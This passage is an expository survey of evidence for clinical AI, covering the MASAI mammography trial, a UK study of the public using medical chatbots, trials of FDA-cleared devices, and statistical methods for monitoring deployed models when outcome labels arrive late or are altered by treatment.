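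### The MASAI trial of breast screening

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden tested a deep network inside a working screening programme. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

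The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results for nearly 106,000 women. The detection rates in the table come from an earlier analysis of the same trial, which *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises.

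| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the trial's AI group found more cancers with 44% less reading and without raising more false alarms. That is about as favourable a result as any clinical AI system has had.

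For interval cancers, the trial showed only that AI-supported reading did not raise the rate by more than 20%, the limit the researchers had set beforehand. The ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18, just below the limit of 1.20. The interval also includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI prevents interval cancers. The introduction to Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) nevertheless presents the 12% reduction as an achievement. Even in a trial of this size, the ratio rests on about 82 cancers in one group and 93 in the other.

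Sensitivity improved mainly because screening found more cancers. In the AI group it was

$$\frac{6.4}{6.4 + 1.55} \approx 80.5\%$$

If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have appeared before the next screening. Some would have been found then, at a later stage, and others might never have caused harm. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel leans towards the view that the benefit is real, because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Only longer follow-up can show how many women benefit from the earlier diagnosis.

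The result is also specific to one way of working. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read every mammogram without seeing the software's result, and the software was an independent third reader. This arrangement cannot save as much reading time, but the software's marks cannot influence the radiologists.

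### Members of the public with medical chatbots

Language models now do very well in medical exams, and many people ask them about symptoms. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps, in an experiment with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each read one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, then named possible conditions and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a web search or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

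When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, their output included a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher in the group without a model. The models alone gave the right course of action in 56.3% of cases. Their users chose it in fewer than 44.2%, which was no better than the group without a model.

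A relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of the transcripts, depending on the model. In the rest, the model had not received or had misread the information it needed. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user began by giving only part of the relevant information. Users also often failed to pick out the right answer from the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. In one case, two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. A model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

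Cheaper tests would not have predicted this result. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with language models playing patients, these simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but their scores on individual scenarios were unrelated to those of real people.

The participants were acting out a written case, so they felt no symptoms and had little at stake. People who are really ill might describe their condition better or worse. The data date from August to October 2024, and developers had replaced all three models by the time the paper appeared. Newer models may respond with better questions, but higher exam scores would not show that they do, because the old models already got most answers right.

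### How many cleared devices have had a trial

Few medical AI products have had a test like MASAI's. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. The review linked 34 of the 1,357 to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward from the start of the study. Twelve devices had peer-reviewed publications, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, serious illness or readmission to hospital. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials, and 25 enrolled fewer than 500 people.

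These counts depend on how the researchers searched. They used a program to collect trial numbers from the FDA's published summaries for cleared devices, then looked up those trials and any papers that cited them. Trials that began after clearance would usually not appear in the summaries, and some summaries were unavailable. The researchers did not search systematically for unregistered studies. They separately searched medical papers for device names together with words such as "mortality" and "readmission", but that search could easily miss a paper about interval cancers.

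The review seems to have missed MASAI, a registered trial of the FDA-cleared product Transpara. MASAI took place only in Sweden, but the review's breakdown by location lists no single-country trial outside the United States. The review also classes four of its 34 supposedly prospective trials as retrospective. It counts three devices as having patient outcomes, but only because their trials made such an outcome the main one, so a trial that recorded deaths as a secondary result would not count.

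Other counts are higher, but randomised trials are rare in those too. An earlier analysis of FDA-authorised devices, reported by MedTech Dive, found that 148 of the 292 devices with validation data had prospective tests, registered or not, and 22 had randomised trials. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found randomised data for six of 691 devices. The exact figure of three is therefore doubtful. Whether the shortage is worse for AI than for other devices is unknown, since Abulibdeh and colleagues had no comparison group.

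### Whether regulators should require trials

Most AI devices reach the US market because their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, which may not have had a trial either. Abulibdeh and colleagues want the FDA to require registered prospective trials before it clears any moderate- or high-risk device. They argue that companies will not run these trials voluntarily, because investors reward clearance and insurers pay for cleared devices whether or not patients benefit.

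They also accept many of the arguments against requiring a trial. A trial has to fit into the routines and record systems of several hospitals, staff need training, and the version under test may be obsolete before the results arrive. MASAI, which tested version 1.7 of Transpara, enrolled its last participant in December 2022 and published its main outcome in January 2026. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* has since compared that version with version 2.1 on stored Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the older one. For interval cancers the figures were 44.5% and 45.0%. An old trial may therefore still be a fair guide to a new version, but a test on stored images cannot show whether radiologists will respond to the new scores in the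 same way.

How much workplace testing a system needs depends largely on how well doctors already understand how accurate outputs lead to healthier patients. Breast screening reduces deaths, so finding more invasive cancers at the same false positive rate is a good reason to expect benefit. MASAI found detection 29% higher with AI, and two non-randomised studies that the European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel cites found it 17% and 18% higher. The benefit of a hospital alert depends on how a busy nurse responds to it, and the benefit of a chatbot depends on how a worried person with no medical training uses it. Bean's results show how badly a chatbot's accuracy can mislead as a guide to its benefit. Requiring the same testing for all 1,357 devices would demand too much of some and too little of others.

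Abulibdeh and colleagues propose tests on varied stored data before clearance, a prospective study of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, and an outcome trial of at least 2,000 patients afterwards. If the invented hospital's alert prevented a quarter of deaths, a trial of 2,000 patients would have only about an 11% chance of detecting the effect. Such a trial could measure more common outcomes, but a failure to find fewer deaths would be very weak evidence that the alert doesn't prevent them.

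### Designs that make trials cheaper or faster

Assigning individual patients is often impractical on a ward. A nurse who gets alerts about half her patients may watch the others more closely too, which would hide some of the benefit. In a cluster trial, researchers assign whole wards or hospitals instead. Patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes, so each one adds less information, and the number of patients has to grow by a factor of

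$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of patients per ward and $\rho$ measures how alike they are. With 500 patients per ward and a $\rho$ of only 0.002, the factor is about 2. The hospital's trial of 31,000 patients becomes one of 62,000 on 124 wards, which would take several hospitals.

A stepped-wedge trial turns a staged release into an experiment. In a hospital testing a deep-learning alert, all wards start without the alert and switch to it in random order until every ward has it. This suits a hospital whose managers have already decided to introduce the alert but cannot install it everywhere at once. The drawback is that patients treated with the alert mostly come later in the trial than those treated without it. If a flu epidemic arrives halfway through, the result depends on how well the researchers' statistical model separates the epidemic's effect from the alert's.

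Researchers can also save on follow-up by running a registry-based trial, which takes outcomes from existing records, such as a register of deaths or cancers. They can include very many people at little extra cost, but can measure only the outcomes that the register holds. A register of deaths, for example, would not record whether nurses found an alert exhausting. Trials inside breast-screening programmes make a similar saving because the women are coming to the clinic anyway, which helped MASAI enrol its participants in 20 months.

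Researchers can also get answers sooner by publishing planned early results while they wait for the slower outcome. MASAI reported on safety after the first 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the detection rates at that point as 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes a trial that offers extra scans to women whose mammograms looked clear to radiologists but received a high AI score. Its main outcome, advanced cancer, takes 27 months to measure, but the protocol allowed the researchers to first publish the number of cancers the scans found. A hospital could use such early figures to decide whether to continue, but, as with MASAI's extra cancers, finding more disease does not always mean preventing more harm.

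## Monitoring performance when true outcomes arrive late or never

A hospital may use a system for years after its trial ends. To check whether the system still works, the hospital has to compare new predictions with new labels, which can take days or months to arrive. Some labels never arrive, because collecting them would require staff to follow each patient for years or order tests that ordinary care does not include. *One-class support vector machines for detecting population drift* explains that doing this routinely would be prohibitively expensive.

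### Four hospital systems that nobody changed

Kopanitsa followed four systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after release. Nobody altered the models, their inputs or their alert thresholds in that time, so a lasting decline had to come from changes in their environment. The table shows each system's label lag (the time between a prediction and the arrival of its label) and its performance before release, in the first six months of use and in later months.

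| System | What it predicts | Label lag | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 1 to 3 days | 0.82 → 0.81 → 0.78 | 1.01 → 0.88 → 0.71 |
| B | Sepsis | 3 to 14 days | 0.80 → 0.79 → 0.75 | 0.99 → 0.86 → 0.69 |
| C | A diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 2 to 8 weeks | 0.84 → 0.83 → 0.82 | 1.02 → 0.93 → 0.85 |
| D | A bad outcome within 30 days of a scan | 7 to 30 days | 0.86 → 0.83 → 0.79 | 1.03 → 0.95 → 0.89 |

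The calibration slope measures whether predicted risks are spread out by the right amount. A slope of 1 is correct, and a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. Suppose System A gives one patient a risk of 50% and another a risk of 5%. The first patient's predicted odds are 19 times the second's. With a slope of 0.71, the real odds differ by a factor of only 19<sup>0.71</sup>, or about 8.

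System A's calibration slope fell to 0.88 in the first six months, but a hospital that tracked only AUROC would have noticed almost no change. Kopanitsa concludes that calibration tends to fail before ranking does. This fits Systems A and B well but fits System D poorly, because D's AUROC fell by 0.07 in all and its early change in slope was small enough to be chance.

The decline was more strongly associated with missing inputs than with changes in the patients. For System A, the standardised coefficient linking missing inputs to calibration slope was −0.42, compared with −0.05 for patient demographics, a value compatible with no link. The missing inputs were mostly recent vital signs, laboratory results still pending at the time of prediction, and unfinished staff notes. A hospital can count missing inputs immediately, without waiting for outcome labels.

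The study covers one institution and has one author, and outsiders cannot easily check the results because the systems are anonymous. It also shows only associations. Each system has at most 24 monthly data points, and two quantities that both drift for two years will correlate even if neither affects the other. Kopanitsa's pooled analysis adjusts for time, which only partly solves this problem. Kopanitsa also excluded systems that their owners had retrained or adjusted, so the results do not show how well a maintained system performs over time.

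### How long a fall in sensitivity goes unnoticed

Suppose the sensitivity of the invented hospital alert falls from 0.80 to 0.70. To have an 80% chance of detecting this with a one-sided 5% test, the hospital needs

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.80 \times 0.20} + 0.842\sqrt{0.70 \times 0.30}}{0.80 - 0.70}\right)^2 \approx 109$$

true cases. At 70 cases a week, this takes less than two weeks, plus the label lag. A fall half as large, to 0.75, would take about 418 cases, or six weeks.

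For the hospital alert, the lag is only a little over 48 hours. If labels took eight weeks, as they sometimes did for System C, the hospital would notice the fall in sensitivity after nearly ten weeks. At 0.70, the alert misses seven more patients a week than before, so it would have missed about 67 more by then.

The wait is much longer for small groups. If 5% of patients belong to a group in which the condition is as common as elsewhere, the group has 3.5 true cases a week, and collecting 109 takes about 31 weeks. The hospital is also unlikely to notice a decline within the group from its overall figures. If sensitivity fell to 0.70 in this group alone, overall sensitivity would drop from 0.80 to 0.795.

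The team also has to wait until all of a week's labels have arrived. Staff may confirm flagged cases sooner, because a nurse is already watching those patients. After one day the records might contain 50 of the 56 flagged cases but only 7 of the 14 missed ones, and sensitivity would appear to be 88% instead of 80%.

### Testing every week without constant false alarms

The hospital wants to check the alert every week, but false alarms accumulate over repeated tests, as they do with the weekly checks in a staged release. If the alert still works as well as before, 52 independent weekly tests at the 5% level have about a 93% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Instead of tightening the weekly limit, the team can use a sequential test, which remains valid however often they look at the results.

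One kind works like a bet against the alert. The team starts with an imaginary stake of 1. Each time a patient develops the condition, it multiplies the stake by 1.5 if the alert missed the patient and by 0.875 if the alert caught the patient. These multipliers are 0.30/0.20 and 0.70/0.80, the probability of each result at a sensitivity of 0.70 divided by its probability at 0.80. If sensitivity is still 0.80, the average multiplier is

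$$0.20 \times 1.5 + 0.80 \times 0.875 = 1$$

so the bet is fair. A stake that starts at 1 in a fair bet has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The team can therefore check after every patient for as long as it likes, raise the alarm when the stake reaches 20, and still have at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. If sensitivity is 0.70 from the start, the stake reaches 20 after about 110 true cases on average, roughly as many as the single test needs.

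The bet works badly if the alert performs well for a year and then deteriorates, because by then the stake will have shrunk almost to nothing and will take a very long time to recover. Engineers usually avoid this by resetting the stake to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart is the same method applied to the logarithm of the stake. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) traces the chart to a 1954 paper by Page. According to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, researchers have since tried such charts on clinical AI.

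If the team resets the stake, it can no longer limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%, but it can still control how often false alarms occur. Raising the threshold from 20 to 3,640 keeps false alarms at least 3,640 true cases apart on average, which is a year's worth at this hospital. If sensitivity then fell to 0.70, the chart would raise an alarm after about four weeks on average, plus the delay in getting labels.

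Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, compared a betting test with ordinary repeated testing on artificial data streams. The betting test raised no false alarms but took 20% longer to detect real changes. When a change was borderline, repeated testing reached a verdict in 63% of runs, but the verdicts split almost evenly between two opposite conclusions. Neither kind of test can make up for late labels. Another monitor in the study detected a change after 1,300 cases with no label delay, after 2,300 with a delay of 1,000 cases, and after 3,300 with a delay of 2,000.

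### How label-free methods work

Because labels arrive late, many teams monitor something they can measure immediately. The simplest approach is to compare recent inputs with older ones. For example, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test on a blood value compares the share of patients below each level last year with the share this week. The team finds the largest gap between these shares and calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that large.

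Banks often use the population stability index (PSI) instead. The team divides the old values into bins, usually ten with equal numbers of cases, and calculates

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_b (q_b - p_b)\ln\frac{q_b}{p_b}$$

where $p_b$ is the share of old cases in bin $b$ and $q_b$ the share of new ones. Identical shares give 0, and a common rule treats anything above 0.2 as drift.

Both methods examine one input at a time, so they can miss a change in how inputs combine. A team can catch such changes by training a second model to distinguish old patients from new ones. If that model does clearly better than guessing when tested on patients it has not seen, the inputs have changed. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can also detect these changes, by comparing the averages of many functions of the inputs between the two groups.

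Out-of-distribution detectors look for individual cases unlike the training data. One type is a network trained to compress each example into a few numbers and reconstruct the example from them. It learns to reconstruct familiar inputs well, so a large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar one. The team sets a limit based on the errors for ordinary cases and flags any case whose error exceeds it.

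Other methods estimate performance from the model's confidence. Suppose the predicted risks of the 149 patients flagged this week add up to 56, and those of the 851 unflagged patients add up to 14. If the risks are calibrated, about 70 patients will develop the condition, and the alert has flagged about 56 of them. The hospital can then estimate a sensitivity of 0.80 before it knows any outcomes.

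Average thresholded confidence is another way to estimate accuracy on unlabelled cases from a model's confidence. If the model was right on 90% of old labelled cases, the team finds the confidence level that 90% of those cases exceeded. If only 80% of new cases exceed it, the team estimates that accuracy has fallen to 80%.

*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports the error in such estimates of sensitivity and precision (positive predictive value). In one experiment on small photographs with artificial shifts, estimates from raw confidence were off by 40.2 percentage points on average. Average thresholded confidence reduced the error to 17.1 points, and setting a separate threshold for each class reduced it to 8.5. An overestimate of 8.5 points would nearly hide a fall in sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.70.

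A hospital can also work backwards from the number of alerts. If a share $\pi$ of patients develop the condition, and sensitivity and specificity are still 0.80 and 0.90, the alert should flag a share of $0.80\pi + 0.10(1-\pi)$. If it now flags 121 patients in 1,000 instead of 149, then

$$\pi = \frac{0.121 - 0.10}{0.80 - 0.10} = 0.03$$

so the condition has become less common, falling from 7% of patients to 3%.

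Another approach builds on a finding by D'Amour and colleagues that networks with equal test scores can behave differently on unfamiliar data. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes D3M, which checks whether models that fit the old data similarly well disagree more than usual on new cases. The method's statistical guarantees hold only under stated assumptions, and its detection rate varied noticeably between runs.

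### Why inputs cannot reveal every failure

All these methods use only the inputs and what the models compute from them. Suppose 1,000 patients at one hospital have identical blood results, and 300 of them develop the condition. At another hospital, 1,000 patients have the same results, but doctors give them a preventive drug that the network has no data on, and only 150 develop the condition.

The network predicts the same risk, say 30%, for every patient in both hospitals. This is correct at the first hospital and twice the true risk at the second. Because the inputs are the same, the number of alerts, the model's confidence and any other statistic calculated from them are also the same. A detector that raised an alarm at the second hospital would also raise one at the first, where nothing is wrong. Its chance of detecting the problem therefore equals its false alarm rate, regardless of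 how many patients it monitors or which statistic it uses.

The argument still applies to real patients, who differ from one another. If the drug halved every patient's risk and left the mix of blood results unchanged, no input statistic could show the effect. Oda tested this with artificial streams in which the rule linking inputs to outcomes changed halfway through. A model trained to distinguish old inputs from new ones failed to detect any of these changes, although it detected a change in the inputs within 1,000 cases.

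To draw conclusions about performance without labels, a team therefore has to add an assumption that the data cannot confirm:

| Method | Added assumption | How it could fail at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on inputs | Performance changes when the inputs change, and only then | A new drug lowers risk while blood results stay the same |
| Out-of-distribution detector | The model's errors are mostly on unfamiliar cases | The alert misses patients with ordinary blood results |
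| Estimates from confidence | Confidence is still related to correctness as it was before | Predicted risks become too extreme |
| Counting alerts | Sensitivity and specificity have not changed | The alert flags fewer patients because it misses more of them |
| Disagreement between models | The models do not all make the same new mistake | All the models learned the same shortcut |

Some of these assumptions are reasonable for particular changes. When a hospital replaces a scanner, for example, the disease stays the same, and the danger is that the network misreads the new images. Confidence is harder to rely on. In two of Kopanitsa's systems, calibration deteriorated first, so estimates based on confidence would have been wrong when the hospital most needed them.

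### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible outcomes instead of a single one, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the truth. Suppose a hospital wants the set to contain the true outcome 90% of the time. It takes 999 recent patients who have known outcomes and were not in the training data. Each patient's score is 1 minus the probability the network gave to the actual outcome. The hospital sorts the scores and notes the 900th smallest.

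For a new patient, the hospital reports every outcome whose score would be no higher than the 900th lowest of the other 999 patients' scores. The report may be "will develop the condition", "will not" or both. If the new patient comes from the same source as the other 999, the score for the patient's true outcome is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900, and the report then includes the true outcome. This holds even for a bad network, but the hospital will then often have to report both outcomes.

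The 90% is an average over all patients, so a system could reach it, just as it could reach high accuracy, by always reporting "will not" and missing every case. The hospital can prevent this by setting separate limits for patients who did and did not develop the condition, but it then needs enough true cases to set the first limit.

The guarantee no longer holds when new patients stop resembling the earlier ones. Suppose 10% of patients with a certain blood result used to develop the condition and 20% now do. A report of "will not" for these patients used to be right 90% of the time and is now right 80%. If only the mix of patients has changed, and the hospital knows how, it can restore the guarantee by giving more weight to earlier patients who resemble the new ones. Weighting cannot correct for a change in the risk itself, as in this example.

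Conformal scores can also feed a sequential test. WATCH, a 2025 method, uses a betting-based test for changes in a deployed model's scores and adjusts for mild changes in the inputs. Oda wrote a new version of WATCH, which detected one kind of abrupt change within 34 to 51 cases, whereas Oda's own monitor needed at least 500. But WATCH missed three of five subtler changes, and on two of five streams without any change it gave false alarms at every threshold tried. Oda was testing a rival method on artificial data, so these results are weak evidence of how WATCH would perform in a hospital.

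### Drift detectors on real data

Drift detectors are hard to score on real drift because researchers usually do not know when the drift began, as *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) points out. Researchers can insert artificial changes into real data, as that paper does with seven data streams, or look at periods when they know something changed.

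*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) took the second approach with the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. A network predicted death in hospital within two weeks, and a detector compared the network's outputs for different groups and periods. The detector responded when one hospital changed how many blood tests it ordered for heart failure (BNP) and blood clots (D-dimer), but not when two other hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for heart damage.

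The changes in test ordering also affected performance, with the AUROC falling by 0.12 among patients with respiratory disease. Whether the detector found a shift during the pandemic depended on the period it examined. It found none across the COVID-19 period as a whole, but with a moving 14-day window it found one in April 2020, during the first lockdown. The researchers knew which changes to look for, so the study is a better test of whether a detector responds to known events than of how many unknown ones it would miss.

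A detector can also respond to changes that do no harm. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* used 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital system before and after COVID-19 arrived. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that monitors can detect a change in the data while average performance stays the same.

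Badea and colleagues then studied this difference directly by altering chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring or rotating them, and giving them to two existing networks. A monitor of the networks' internal representations raised an alarm in 97% of tests, and a monitor of their outputs in 52%. On unaltered images, both gave false alarms in 3% to 7% of tests. When the researchers changed the internal representations in a way that left every output the same, the representation monitor still raised an alarm every time.

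The researchers next tested which label-free signals could predict harm. The best signal for the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, was the size of the shift in the average output probability. It predicted the change in Brier score with an average error of 0.0068, compared with 0.0148 for assuming the average harm seen in other tests. But when the same signal was used to predict the loss of AUROC, its error was 63% larger than that from assuming the average loss. A team therefore has to choose a signal for the kind of harm it worries about. Both networks had fallen short of the researchers' own minimum AUROC, but two others that met a lower minimum also showed that a detectable change can be harmless.

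False alarms depend heavily on how many cases the team tests at once. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data that did not drift. With 50 cases a day, the PSI raised a false alarm on all 30 days. With 150 it did so on about 12 days, and with 300 on none. Chance explains much of this, because with ten bins and 50 cases, random variation alone gives each input an average PSI of about 0.18 (9/50), just below the usual limit of 0.2.

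The KS test raised a false alarm on an average of 0.4 days or fewer out of 30, which is surprisingly good, since even a single test at the 5% level should average 1.5. Singh also writes that a stricter threshold greatly reduced false alarms, but the detailed counts are the same with and without it. The results for the PSI are more convincing, and they matter because hospitals may soon use fixed limits. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* (Al-Horani and Tadesse, 2026) proposes investigating when the PSI exceeds 0.1 and retraining when it exceeds 0.2. It recommends that institutions adjust these limits to their own patients and tolerance for risk. A ward with 50 patients a day that used the limits unchanged would be investigating nearly all the time.

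Detectors have done better at telling whole hospitals apart. *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on the oversight of medical AI, tested a version of the KS method on two hospitals' records. With batches of 500 or more patients, the method always distinguished the second hospital from the first, and it raised no false alarms on batches from the first. But those batches were random samples from one pool of patients. A hospital that compares January with July will see seasonal differences that random samples lack, so its false alarm rate will probably be higher.

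Few figures are available from monitors in daily use. *Clinical Validation and Post-Implementation Performance Monitoring of a Neural Network-Assisted Approach* describes a laboratory that uses a network to look for leukaemia cells remaining after treatment. Its out-of-distribution detector flagged 26 of 874 samples in six months, or about one a week. These were mostly isolated unusual samples, and the laboratory found no systematic drift. It had decided beforehand to treat flags as drift only if at least five samples on the same day deviated in the same direction. This is a sensible way to avoid starting a larger investigation over odd individual cases.

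Someone still has to find the cause of an alarm. Leest and colleagues give the example of a website where visits from younger users suddenly drop. If the cause is an advertising campaign aimed at older shoppers, the right response is to wait. If it is a competitor's sale, the model should be retrained, and if it is a fault in the data pipeline, the pipeline should be repaired. The drift statistic is the same in all three cases, so the engineer has to check marketing plans and error logs.

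### Random audits as a way to buy labels

If labels do not arrive by themselves, a hospital can pay for some. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) discusses an important case, in which software would report the X-rays it classified as normal and no radiologist would look at them. UK law currently forbids this because a human has to sign every report, but Oxipit has European approval for a product that works this way.

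Radiology departments normally check quality by looking for discrepancies between reports, which they cannot do when only software reads an X-ray. Staff might discover a missed tumour only when the patient returns with symptoms, and even then they might not report the error, since they report few problems with medical devices. Nash and colleagues therefore suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the software classified as normal.

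Checking a random sample avoids the assumptions that label-free methods make. If radiologists read a random 5% of these X-rays, the error rate they find is an unbiased estimate of the rate among all of them, even if the scanners, the patients or the disease has changed. But the estimate depends on how accurately the radiologists read the X-rays. They can miss a faint tumour too, and Nash and colleagues point out that there is no agreed definition of a normal chest X-ray.

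The audit also uses up some of the time that the software saves. Studies that Nash and colleagues cite found sensitivities above 99% for abnormal X-rays when researchers set the software to be cautious, but specificities of only 28% to 67%. Suppose that a department takes 10,000 chest X-rays a month, of which 4,000 are abnormal, and that the software has a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 50%. It would report 3,040 as normal:

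| | Abnormal | Normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software reports as normal | 40 | 3,000 | 3,040 |
| Radiologist reads | 3,960 | 3,000 | 6,960 |
| Total | 4,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |

About 1.3% of the X-rays reported as normal are abnormal. If sensitivity fell from 99% to 98%, the number of missed patients would double to 80 a month, and that share would rise to 2.6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this with a one-sided 5% test, radiologists would have to read about 630 of the X-rays reported as normal, or a fifth of a month's total. If they read 150 a month, detection would take a little over four months, during which the software would miss about 170 more patients than at 99% sensitivity.

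Radiologists can estimate the software's error rate more precisely with the same effort by reading a larger share of the X-rays it classified with low confidence. They then have to weight the results, as in importance sampling. If they read one in five low-confidence X-rays and one in 50 of the rest, each error counts as 5 in the first group and 50 in the second. The estimate is more precise if most errors are among the low-confidence X-rays, but less precise if the software is often wrong with high confidence.

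A department could also use easily collected signals to decide when to label extra X-rays. It might routinely read 150 X-rays a month, and read 630 at once if an input monitor raised an alarm or the scanner settings changed. It would still need the routine audit to find errors that appear without any change in the images.

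## Measuring a system that changes the outcomes it predicts

A hospital can promptly record whether each patient developed the condition and still misjudge its alert system, because doctors and nurses act on the predictions. If they prevent the condition in a patient who would otherwise have developed it, the correct alert counts as a false alarm.

The weekly figures for the invented alert have so far ignored this. Suppose that every flagged patient now gets a drug that prevents half the cases among them. The network and the patients are the same as before, but the records differ:

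| | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who develop the condition | 56 of 149 | 28 of 149 |
| Unflagged patients who develop it | 14 of 851 | 14 of 851 |
| Apparent positive predictive value | 38% | 19% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Apparent false alerts per 1,000 patients | 93 | 121 |

The hospital claimed the alert would miss at most 25% of cases and raise at most 100 false alerts per 1,000 patients. The alert now seems to miss 33% and raise 121, exceeding both limits, although 28 fewer patients a week develop the condition.

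### Why successful treatment looks like drift

A team that expected a sensitivity of 0.80 would need about 63 recorded cases, or a week and a half of data, to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall to 0.67. The blood results have not changed, so the team would probably conclude that the relation between inputs and outcomes had drifted.

More labels of the same kind would not correct this mistake. The records would show 28 cases a week if only 42 flagged patients would now develop the condition untreated and the drug prevented a third of these cases, or if only 28 would and the drug did nothing. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) argue more generally in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* that outcomes recorded while people act on a risk score do not determine what the risk would have been without it. According to *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and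 updating AI-enabled tools*, telling the two causes apart still requires new methods.

This also makes earlier evidence of drift harder to interpret. In the four hospital systems that Kopanitsa followed, predicted risks became too extreme after release. Successful treatment of high-risk patients would have the same effect, and the study did not examine whether patients' outcomes improved.

Retraining on such records can make the alert dangerous. Suppose some patients have an untreated risk of 16% and the alert's threshold is 10%. The alert flags them, the drug halves their risk, and 8% develop the condition. A network retrained on those records assigns them a risk of 8% and stops flagging them, so they go untreated and 16% develop the condition. After the next retraining, the alert would flag them again.

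Researchers faced this problem when they prepared the fourth version of Scotland's SPARRA score, which predicts emergency hospital admissions. Family doctors could already see scores from the third version and, according to *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, may have acted on them, which complicates replacing that version.

### Predictions that make themselves come true

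The opposite error arises when staff withhold care from patients who are predicted to do badly. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. A model uses tumour growth rate to predict each patient's chance of living another six months, and the hospital treats only the patients with the highest chances. Fast-growing tumours kill sooner but also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who would benefit most.

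Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. When everyone received radiotherapy, 70 of the first group and 50 of the second lived six months. If the second group no longer receives it, only 30 of them live that long. Twenty more people die within six months, yet the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because the two groups' survival rates now differ more. In simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues, some harmful models gained more than 0.1 in AUROC, and models could cause harm while their AUROC stayed stable or rose even when treatment effects were not extreme.

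A calibration check would at least reveal a change, since the model predicted 50% survival for the second group and 30% survived. Retraining would remove this warning. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. In its example, a hospital does not offer ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. A patient with lung failure after a stem-cell transplant is given a 9% chance, goes without the machine and dies. After retraining on such cases, the model predicts 0%. If ECMO improved in the meantime, the hospital would not find out, because no such patient receives it.

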